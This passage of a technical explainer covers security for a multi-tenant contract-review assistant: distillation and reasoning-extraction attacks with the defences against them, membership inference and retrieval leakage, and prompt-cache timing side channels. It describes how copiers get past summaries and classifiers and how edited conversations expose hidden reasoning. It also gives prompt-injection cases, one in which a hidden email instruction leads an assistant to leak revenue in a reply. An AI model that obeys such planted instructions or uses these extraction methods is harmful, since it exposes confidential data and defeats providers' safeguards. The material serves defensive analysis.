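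Even the 40% depends on an unusually passive copier that asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues describe a copier by how many queries it can make, how many distinct questions it has, and which features the service offers. They then repeated the test with 5,231 questions, varying the number of queries and the features offered.

Deleting repeated passages was enough to make the altered text useful for training again at all five strengths tested. When the copier could also retry after wrong answers, with twice as many queries as questions, the student model recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three weakest strengths. Prefilling a single fixed word added about five percentage points, and with enough queries the student recovered almost fully at every strength.

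Limiting repeated questions would not solve this, because honest customers also have to ask again when a defence gives them a wrong answer. A limit tight enough to stop the copier would stop them too. However, the copier in this test could tell which questions to ask again because the mathematics problems came with correct answers. Someone copying the contract assistant would rarely have correct answers to check against.

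Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found another way these tests overstate how well the defence works. After distillation, copiers can train the student further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. When antidistillation sampling was strong enough to cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the student was worse off at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. The effect lasted only at a strength that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, and Javaheri and colleagues attribute this simply to the student having had a very bad teacher.

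Cruder alterations do no better. Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher and tested nine versions of the answers, including these:

| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Share of its own maths score that the teacher lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | None |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 7.9% |
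| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 23.5% |
| Cut off after 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 4.1% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 83.9% |

Wrong answers reduced the teacher's maths score for customers by nearly a quarter, but reduced the student's score by less than 2%. Paraphrasing did not reduce the student's maths score at all. This makes sense because a paraphrase that keeps what a customer needs also keeps nearly all of what a student can learn from.

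Removing the working is the only change in the table that greatly harmed the student, but the figures are hard to interpret. Deleting the working after the model has finished can't make a correct final answer wrong, so the teacher's fall from 78.4% to 12.6% suggests that the filter often deleted or damaged the answer as well. If so, Jiang's test overstates what customers lose when a provider hides only the working, and perhaps also what copiers lose. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, so results for an unrelated pair could differ.

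Providers can alter a model's input as well as its output. Libon and colleagues cite leaked Claude Code source code showing that Anthropic's service silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to the prompt in some sessions, presumably to contaminate session records that others collect for training.

### What hidden reasoning is worth to a copier

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists copying a model's reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. A student model trained on that reasoning can learn how to divide up a problem, as well as what the result should look like. Protected reasoning can also reveal information that the model withheld from its final answer, according to OpenAI's September 2026 account of a copying campaign.

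According to 许, Anthropic tested how well summaries protect against copying by training student models on either the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of it. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

How much copying the summaries prevented depends on the student model's score before training, which the paper does not report. The summaries preserved 44% of the gain from the full reasoning if the student started at 65%, and 72% if it started at 50%. In either case, a copier can still get a useful model from the summaries alone.

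OpenAI reached a similar result in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), the student models learned coding and defensive security. Those trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries, even after a light round of reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues found that the advantage can disappear. They gave a small, weak model the summaries and final answers and had it write a plausible full working for each. These workings need not match the real reasoning to be useful. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on them did worse at first than one trained on the real reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the two did about equally well on two difficult maths tests.

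The researchers repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they could compare the results with those from real hidden reasoning, extracted by a method disclosed to the providers. The student model again did about as well with the invented reasoning as with the real reasoning.

The reason is that reinforcement learning needs correct attempts to learn from. Suppose a student model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it solves a certain problem once in 5,000 tries, it has about a 1% chance of producing at least one correct attempt. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 50, the chance is 73%. A rough imitation of the teacher's reasoning may be enough to achieve that, and reinforcement learning then trains the student to solve the problem reliably.

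These findings only partly conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI used a light round of reinforcement learning, and O'Shei does not mention any attempt to expand the summaries. The subjects also differ. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, with small student models, and a few lines of summary may leave out more of a long software task than of a maths problem. It is unclear whether more training of OpenAI's student models would have narrowed the gap.

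Summaries should protect best where answers can't be checked automatically, because reinforcement learning then has no reliable signal. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is right, but not whether advice about a liability clause is sound. For code and mathematics, summaries will probably only add to a capable copier's costs. Javaheri and colleagues regard the expansion step as cheap, and a laboratory trying to build the best model it can would use reinforcement learning anyway.

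Any single comparison of student models deserves some caution. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse because of subtle interactions in the training data. But a copier can choose which of its collected data to train on. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students gained appreciable ability from summaries even without such selection, and recommends testing defences against students that filter or reweight their data.

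A provider can go further and refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Javaheri and colleagues cite Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity questions, which reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy those skills. Refusal is reasonable when a subject is dangerous and has few legitimate users, but a company that sells contract advice can't refuse questions about contracts.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

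Hiding reasoning is harder in a conversation of several turns because the model works better if it can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's programming interface gives developers the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the model can read but they can't, and developers send the blocks back with each new request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the part of the conversation that precedes a block to get Claude to print the block's contents. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted, which began in early July 2026, also relied on manipulating conversations.

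The defence is to accept a block only with the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's service compares the developer's standing instructions, the available tools and the earlier messages with the originals, and returns an error if any differ.

A message authentication code is a standard way to build such a check. The service computes a short code from the conversation, the reasoning and a secret key, and attaches it to the block. When the block returns, the service computes the code again and checks that it matches. Changing even one word of the conversation produces a different code, and an attacker can't compute the right one without the key. The calculation takes about a millisecond for a conversation of 100,000 words, so the check adds almost nothing to the user's wait.

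Developers who use Anthropic's models can have the service remove mismatched blocks instead of returning an error. The request then succeeds, but the model responds without the earlier reasoning. OpenAI's service removes the reasoning automatically, according to O'Shei.

An attacker could try to get round the check by moving a block to another model or account. Javaheri and colleagues describe earlier research in which a weaker model from the same family decoded a stronger model's encrypted reasoning and printed it. 许 reports that Anthropic now prevents older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. On Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked account, so banned distillers can't easily continue harvested conversations from a new account.

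Tying encrypted reasoning blocks to an account also benefits customers. The reasoning may contain private details that do not appear in the visible conversation, and someone who shares a transcript may not realise that it includes the blocks. The restriction makes it harder for a recipient to extract those details.

The ban on edited conversations covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic began with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse came from them. A distiller with an older account could still edit conversations with the four earlier models, though it would face the other defences.

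### Blocking requests for the reasoning

A copier can also try to persuade the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, without altering the conversation. Providers train models to refuse and use classifiers to catch the attempts that training doesn't stop. Anthropic's two-stage classifier has reportedly stopped attempts to have Claude translate earlier reasoning into another language or put it inside special markers.

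The classifier's false-positive rate, below 0.1%, is presumably an average over all traffic, and the rate could be higher for the contract assistant's users. Lawyers have good reason to ask how the assistant reached a conclusion, and a request to set out the argument step by step can resemble an attempt to extract reasoning. The company should test the classifier on such questions before relying on the average.

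Anthropic estimates that its new methods together cut reasoning tokens by 90 to 99%, according to a company statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A large copying campaign could still fill an entire training set after a 90% cut, but probably not after a 99% cut. Interconnects estimates that two of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them from MiniMax's campaign. A 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion, and a 99% cut 1.5 to 4 billion. Olmo 3, an open model, used about 20 billion tokens for the stage of training where such data is useful. The comparison is rough because the Interconnects estimate covers whole exchanges and Anthropic's percentages cover reasoning.

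Anthropic can also count only the distillers it recognises. If some have changed their methods and escaped notice, the true reduction is smaller.

OpenAI measured how often deliberate attempts to extract its models' reasoning succeeded. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that the average success rate in internal tests fell from 54% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei specifies that this result covers reasoning from earlier prompts. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) also gives a result for the current request and says the tests used six attack models.

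| Reasoning that the attacker wants | Success rate before | Success rate after | Average attempts per success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | 2, then 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4, then 111 |

If every attempt has the same chance of success, as the last column assumes, extracting earlier reasoning now takes 270 times as many attempts on average. But an attacker can choose the easier target. The best available success rate has fallen from 54.0% to 0.9%, so extracting a piece of reasoning now takes about 60 times as many attempts.

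That is still a large improvement. Collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 11 million attempts, nearly as many as the 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's whole campaign. Many of those attempts would also look suspicious, which gives offline detection more evidence.

An average can hide a weakness, though. If one technique in 500 worked every time and the others never did, the average success rate would also be 0.2%, and attackers would soon find and share the one that worked. The tests also can't include attacks designed later to beat these defences, and such attacks got past all 12 defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

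OpenAI changed several things between the two measurements. DoNews lists adversarial training, classifiers on requests and answers, and isolation between sessions. O'Shei describes a classifier that checks the text a model sends to outside tools, since a model could leak its reasoning there without showing it in the answer. The overall results don't show how much each measure contributed, so another provider can't use them to decide which to adopt first. Neither O'Shei nor DoNews reports a false-positive rate for the classifiers, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare their effect on honest users with that of Anthropic's system.

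Blocking distillers also costs the provider revenue in the short term, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away their traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. Blocked distillers can also move to a provider with weaker defences, which limits how much one company can achieve alone.

### What honest developers lose

On a model that ties reasoning to its conversation, the contract assistant's first request after condensing earlier turns would fail. If the owner had not prepared for this, lawyers would see errors only in long conversations, which a quick test before release could easily miss.

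The owner could let the service drop the old reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can make the model produce many more tokens, because it may have to redo that reasoning. If the model repeats 1,500 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the lawyer waits another 30 seconds and the company pays for the same work twice. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap.

A more lasting solution is Anthropic's feature for condensing conversations, which was still in beta when the company described it. It can keep recent turns word for word and prepare the summary in the background. Developers who switch to it give up some control over what the summary preserves. For contracts, a summary could leave out an exception to a clause, so the owner would need to test the feature on real conversations first.

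Some security measures could also trigger the check that protects the reasoning, because they change the conversation. Examples include taking away the assistant's email tool after it reads an outside document and removing a suspicious passage from an earlier message. Anthropic offers a beta feature for changing tools without editing earlier turns. The owner could also leave the tool in the list and have ordinary application code refuse to send the email, which would work with any provider.

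Switching models or accounts can also lose the earlier reasoning, which may make the next answer slower and increase token use. A company might use a strong model to analyse a contract and a cheaper one for follow-up questions, but the cheaper model may not be able to read the strong one's reasoning. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, or to the same Amazon or Google cloud organisation. A company that moves a conversation from Anthropic's platform to Amazon's during an outage would presumably lose the reasoning, though not the conversation. The service doesn't return an error in this case.

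Leaving earlier turns of a conversation unaltered lets the provider reuse stored computation more often, which reduces costs and response times. A developer whose product already does this has little to change and loses no speed. Developers can check whether their product alters earlier turns by replaying a sample of recent conversations and counting the errors and dropped blocks.

Reduced visibility is harder to make up for. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why a model acts, but argues that it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A developer who sees only a summary may not learn of the problem until the agent has done something destructive. For example, if a hidden line in a contract led the assistant to email files to a stranger, that line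 might appear in the full reasoning several steps before the email, while a summary might reduce those steps to "reviewed the document and prepared a reply".

The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, but it doesn't know which recipients a tenant trusts or which files are confidential. The application company does know, and although it can't see the reasoning, it can record every document the assistant opens and every action it proposes, and hold risky actions for approval.

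## Inference of training data and customers' stored data

The application company decides which confidential files a model trains on and which the assistant can search. Either choice can expose a file to people who aren't allowed to open it.

Suppose a construction firm, one of the contract assistant's tenants, pays to have an existing model fine-tuned, or trained further, on its 10,000 contracts. The firm lets 300 outside contractors use the model to draft bids. They have valid accounts and good reason to ask about contracts, but they compete with one another, and none should learn what the firm pays the others. Separating tenants does not protect this information, because the contractors all use the same tenant's service.

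A dishonest contractor could try four attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this record in the training data? | Testing whether the firm signed a rival's draft contract |
| Training-data extraction | Can the model reproduce the record? | Getting the model to print the rival's contract |
| Model inversion | Can the model fill in a missing detail? | Working out the rival's day rate from the rest of the contract |
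| Retrieval leakage | What is in the documents that the assistant searches? | Asking questions that only the rival's contract can answer |

Model inversion can be hard to distinguish from good guesswork. If scaffolders usually charge about $600 a day, a model might suggest $600 without having seen a particular firm's contracts. The attacker learns more by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. If the original completes a sentence about the firm's daily scaffolding rate with "$585" 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 30% of the time, the figure probably came from the firm's contracts.

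### Comparing a record with reference models

A model usually predicts text from its training data better than new text. The standard measure is loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. Low loss alone proves little, because any model finds a standard clause easy to predict. The most accurate attacks therefore train reference models, some with the record in their training data and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) computes

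Λ = p(loss | record included) / p(loss | record left out)

Suppose a contract has an average loss of 2.0 in reference models trained on it and 2.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If its loss in the target model is 2.1, Λ is about 2.7. That would raise the probability that the target model was trained on the contract from 50% to 73%, or from 1% to less than 3%.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters to run this attack on data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. When the models were trained on their data only once, as is common, the attack ranked a random training text above a random unused one 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 1,000 texts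 that the attack scored highest for one model, 713 were in its training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance.

Success is low because each text is one of millions and the model is trained on it only once. Later training also partly erases the text's effect, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts used late in training were easier to identify. The attack is more accurate when training repeats the texts. Training one model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the ranking figure from 62% to 74%. For another model, the figure rose from 57% after one pass to 80% after ten.

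### Small fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over far less data than pretraining. The attacker may also be able to use the public model the company started from as a reference model.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the two models at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning has usually raised the probability of the correct token. The attack divides the total increase in log-probability at these tokens by the total decrease. It runs each model once per text.

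On a set of news articles, it detected these shares of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Model | All weights fine-tuned | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. Instead of changing a matrix of d × d numbers directly, the common method, LoRA, trains two thin matrices with 2dr numbers in total, where r is their shorter side. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains less than 1% as many numbers, which leaves less room for memorising individual texts. But adapters do not reliably prevent the attack. On a different news collection, the attack detected 46.7% of the texts used to train an adapter for Llama-2.

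Half the texts in these tests were training texts. If a contractor instead tests 100 drafts, only one of which the firm signed, even an attack with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would produce about one false alarm for each correct detection. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that standard methods for reducing overfitting also weaken LiRA, without making the model less accurate.

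The attack by Ilić and colleagues requires token probabilities, which many providers no longer return, so a contractor who gets only text cannot run it. The company training the model can run the attack, and should do so before release.

### Repeated text and output filters

A model can reveal that a record was in its training data without being able to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 texts as training data, but estimated that extracting even the easiest of them with 90% probability would take more than 230,000 attempts. Yet *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly verbatim passages from commercial models, including, in a few cases, whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. Famous books presumably appear many times in web data, unlike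 most web pages.

Removing duplicates before training is therefore a sensible first defence. The firm might have twelve drafts of one contract, a signed copy and several email attachments. Finding duplicates takes some computation before training but adds no delay for users. The software must also catch near-duplicates, since drafts may differ by a few words. Even then, a model trained for three passes over the data processes the remaining copy three times. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) note in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a model can also disclose a confidential policy by paraphrasing it, without having memorised its wording.

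Output filters have the same weakness. They can find account numbers or long copied passages, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that they cannot determine whether an answer came from training data that the user has no right to see. A filter can also help with membership inference. If it blocks any passage copied from the training contracts, a contractor can test whether a draft was among them by pasting it in, asking the assistant to repeat it and seeing whether the answer is blocked. A strict filter would also block the standard clauses that contractors need for their bids.

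### Testing whether a document is in the store

An assistant that searches stored documents can leak them even if it wasn't trained on them. *Riddle Me This!* (2025) describes a membership test made up of natural questions that the assistant can probably answer only if it has a particular document. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of questions from about 30 to five by asking for explanations instead of yes-or-no answers.

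The attacker starts with a copy of the document and has a language model write questions about its specific contents. Each question begins with a short summary to steer the search towards the document. Another model then splits each answer into claims and checks whether the document supports them. Suppose an answer contains a supported claim 80% of the time when the document is in the store and 20% of the time when it is not. If the attacker asks five questions, at least four answers would contain a supported claim 74% of the time for a stored document and 0.7% of the time for one that is not stored.

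Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on four language models, using three collections of scientific and medical documents. The attack ranked a stored document above an absent one 76% to 99% of the time and detected 31% to 91% of stored documents at a 1% false-positive rate. Each test cost the attacker a small fraction of a cent. When the researchers switched off one model's search of the stored documents, its ranking accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, which confirms that the information came from the store.

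Attacks on customers' stored data succeed much more often than those on pretraining data because the assistant copies the stored document into the prompt. A contract in the prompt can determine most of an answer, whereas the same contract would have little effect on a model's weights as one of millions of training documents.

### Permission checks and separate indexes

If the assistant searches only contracts that the user may open, the five questions reveal only what the user could already look up. Without a permission check, a search engine ranks documents by relevance, regardless of who owns them. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) reports a test on a document store with three invented tenants, in which 98% to 100% of attempts to reach another tenant's documents succeeded. With permission checks, none did. The checks also stopped all 90 prompt injections, because the model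 never received the forbidden text.

The checks added about 19 ms, mostly for confirming the user's identity, while answers took several seconds. Arceo and Narsing also recommend running the search on the company's servers, because a tampered application on the user's computer could skip the check. In their tests, moving all of the assistant's tool calls to the server roughly halved the number of requests handled under heavy load and added about three seconds, though streaming would hide some of that delay.

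The service has to check access permissions as part of the search. If it finds the five best matches across all tenants and then deletes the forbidden ones, other tenants' documents may have filled all five places, leaving no results. Arceo and Narsing found that filtering after the search leaked no data, but while it kept every relevant passage in a store of 100 passages, it kept only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000.

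A separate index for each tenant avoids both problems. But giving each tenant its own copy of the whole system, including the model, makes costs rise with the number of tenants, even when most are idle. A shared index is cheaper but exposes every tenant's data if a developer forgets the filter once. That risk is lower if the database applies the filter to every query. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test in which this cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. A difference of two leaks could be chance, but the method should work if every document has the right owner recorded. The contract assistant's owner could use a shared index with the database applying the filter for most tenants, and sell separate indexes to those that want them.

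The permissions of an answer's recipients also matter. Bhatt and colleagues describe an email with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching date. The assistant finds "$7 million" and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. The user sees an ordinary reply and sends it, which reveals the revenue to the attacker. They propose drafting replies only from documents that every recipient may read, unless the user consents to an exception. Under this rule, a lawyer replying to a supplier would have to approve the use of the firm's internal notes or do without them.

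### Deciding who may use a fine-tuned model

Permission checks on documents do not apply to the weights of a model trained on them. Once the firm has trained a model on 10,000 contracts, nobody can disable what the model learned from the 9,400 that contractors may not read. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its fine-tuning data. Microsoft uses an early version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, a service for training models on a company's own files.

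Under this rule, adding training documents can reduce the number of people allowed to use the model. Say the firm has 20 lawyers who may read all 10,000 contracts, while the 300 contractors may read only 600 templates and general agreements. Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination of users and documents that gives the most user-document pairs. A model for the lawyers has 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 pairs, and one for everybody has 320 × 600 = 192,000. The lawyers' model would therefore be chosen, and the contractors could not use it. An administrator can instead name the contractors as intended users and accept the smaller training set.

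The firm could also train both models as adapters on one base model, which would keep storage manageable even with many tenants. At two bytes per parameter, 2,000 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take up 28 terabytes, but adapters at 1% of that size would take up only 0.28 terabytes. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that uses a secret key to select one adapter per request. But *Permit* (2026) argues that separate adapters scale poorly to detailed permissions. A firm whose staff had 50 different sets of permissions might need 50 adapters, and would have to retrain some of them whenever it restricted a document.

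### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record on the trained model. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The definition also limits membership inference, whatever method the attacker uses:

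| ε | e^ε | Most records an attack can detect at 1% false positives, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee by itself rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may do much worse than it allows.

The usual method of differentially private training computes each example's effect on the weights separately, shrinks any effect above a fixed size, sums the results and adds random noise. It needs very large batches to keep the noise from obscuring what the examples have in common.

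The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as "one record". *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter Google model trained from the start with ε = 2, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A 10,000-token contract would span about ten sequences, so ε for the whole contract would rise tenfold to 20, which is too high to be a useful limit. Each copy of a repeated sequence also counts as a separate record, so removing duplicates matters even with differential privacy.

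### What differential privacy costs

Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its own chips, with about 518,000 sequences per step, for a total of 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. The rule that Hayes and colleagues followed, 20 tokens per parameter, would have required only 20 billion. Developers often train small models on far more tokens than that rule suggests, so privacy accounts for only part of the difference.

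The model is also much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and closer to GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

In return, Google's researchers detected no memorised text when they prompted the model with the openings of about a million training samples, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some of its training text.

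In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that private training also leads to more false statements. They had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's.

They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on new articles. For articles about AI, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning lost most of that gain at ε = 16, reaching 33.8%, and all of it at ε = 8, reaching 31.6%. In a separate test with invented facts, a smaller model learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the training data.

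Differential privacy is therefore a poor fit for a model that has to know the terms of particular contracts, because the noise hides those terms. It may suit a model that needs only the firm's drafting style, which thousands of contracts share. But training this way works best with large datasets, and the 600 documents open to contractors are probably too few.

A weak privacy guarantee can still stop known attacks. *JUMP* (2026) tests adapters for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With a weak guarantee of ε = 10, a membership attack ranked training texts above others 51.4% of the time, down from 67.5%. However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, rose from 4.7 to 7.9. Private training is also hard to add correctly to existing libraries and hard to audit, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes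 the Google software behind VaultGemma.

Differential privacy works even less well for stored documents, because every answer uses up some of the total ε. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that spread a total ε of 2 over 20 questions. The share of general-knowledge questions answered correctly fell from 27% to 3%. The contract assistant's average tenant asks 500 questions a day, so it would use up that total in about 20 minutes of office hours. Similar noise did not stop the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, which still ranked stored documents above absent ones 84% to 92% of the time.

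### Can monitoring replace these protections?

The company has to settle permissions and training data during design, because monitoring users' questions detects these attacks poorly. Nguyen and colleagues tried two detectors on their five-question attack. One used GPT-4 to judge whether a question was malicious. The other, Mirabel, flagged questions unusually similar to a single document.

| Document collection | GPT-4: attack questions flagged | GPT-4: ordinary questions flagged | Mirabel: attack questions flagged | Mirabel: ordinary questions flagged |
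|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 6.1% | 3.3% | 73.8% | 59.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 26.3% | 15.1% | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 5.8% | 7.6% | 45.4% | 51.8% |

On the last collection, both detectors flagged ordinary questions more often than attacks.

Choi and colleagues make a better case for Mirabel, which they designed. Mirabel compares a question with every stored document and calculates how similar the closest one should be by chance. In a store of 10,000 documents, it raises an alarm when the closest document's similarity is about five standard deviations above the average. It then hides that document and the system answers from the others, so a false alarm need not leave the user without an answer. This reduced the average accuracy of the *Riddle Me This!* attack from 85% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The share of general-knowledge questions answered correctly fell only from 27% to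 25% on one test and from 73% to 70% on another.

The two papers disagree mainly because they tested different ordinary questions. Several Wikipedia passages may answer a general-knowledge question, so losing one does little harm. Nguyen and colleagues used questions closely tied to particular documents, as a lawyer's questions often are. If a lawyer asks for the liability cap in a named supplier's contract, Mirabel may hide the only document with the answer.

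Monitoring is more useful against large-scale attacks. Testing 2,000 draft contracts takes 10,000 questions, and extracting a typical pretraining text may take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Either would stand out in the logs. Logs can also reveal design mistakes, such as a confidential contract that someone has marked as open to contractors, though a contractor may already have read it by then.

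Strict permissions are also impossible for some products. Choi and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that bases its advice on other patients' records. Its users aren't allowed to open any of those records, so a permission check would leave the chatbot with nothing to search. For such a service, hiding suspiciously close matches may be worthwhile even though some answers are lost. The construction firm has an easier choice, since it can give the contractors a model trained on the 600 documents they are allowed to read and limit their searches to the same files.

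## Timing and traffic leaks in shared serving

Permission checks keep one tenant's documents out of another tenant's prompts. But the tenants' requests still run on the same machines, so the speed of one tenant's answer can depend on what another tenant has recently sent.

The usual cause is a prefix cache, which stores computation for the opening of a prompt. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce its first token. For each prompt token, it computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers it uses when processing later tokens. These depend only on the text up to that point, so two prompts that begin with the same 2,000 tokens need the same keys and values for those tokens. A server that keeps them can skip that work for the second prompt.

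vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, handles each request like this:

1. It cuts the prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens.
2. It computes a label for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's label. Two blocks therefore share a label only if everything before them also matches.
3. It looks up the labels in order and reuses the stored keys and values up to the first label that it can't find.
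4. It computes the rest of the prompt, produces the first token and stores the new blocks.

In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the time to the first token on a 7-billion-parameter model with a shared prompt opening of 2,119 tokens. It was 149.6 ms when the server had to compute everything and 32.8 ms when the opening was cached.

Suppose the contract assistant's owner hosts that model, and each prompt contains short instructions, then the uploaded contract, then the question. A lawyer uploads a supplier's draft agreement, and two minutes later a user at another tenant uploads the same draft. If the instructions and draft come to 2,119 tokens, the second user sees the first token after about 33 ms instead of roughly 150 ms. The second user thus learns that another customer is reviewing the agreement, which could give away an unannounced deal.

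A cutoff at 91 ms, halfway between the two times, separates them well. If network delays had a standard deviation of 20 ms, the user would misjudge fewer than one request in 500. But the user gets only one good measurement, because the test itself puts the draft in the cache. Busy servers also hide short matches, because waiting times of several seconds can obscure a saving of 30 ms.

Checking a guess is far easier than discovering unknown text. Addagada calculates that a 16-token block has about 10^83 possible contents, but confirming one suspected block takes a single request. If every prompt follows a template in which only the supplier's name changes, an attacker with a list of 300 suppliers can test them all with 300 requests. Some servers match cached text token by token instead of in blocks, so an attacker can guess one token at a time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing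 Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two published attacks that recovered text with 89% to 99% success, using roughly 110 to 310 requests per token.

### Sharing within an account

Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial APIs and found caches shared across users on 7 of them. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers then restricted sharing to a single account, such as an organisation, workspace or project.

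This protects the contract assistant from the model provider's other customers, but not the assistant's 2,000 tenants from one another, because all their requests reach the provider through one account. Resellers have the same problem. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, also observed relay services in production that merge their clients' identities.

A cache can leak information even when only one firm's account uses it. A hidden instruction in a contract could make an agent test whether colleagues have sent a particular document, then pass the answer to an outsider. Two teams at a law firm may also have a duty to keep their clients' affairs from each other. A thief with a stolen API key can probe the cache just as an insider can. Anyone who can read the API's usage records may not need to measure response times, because providers report how many tokens came from the cache and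 charge less for them.

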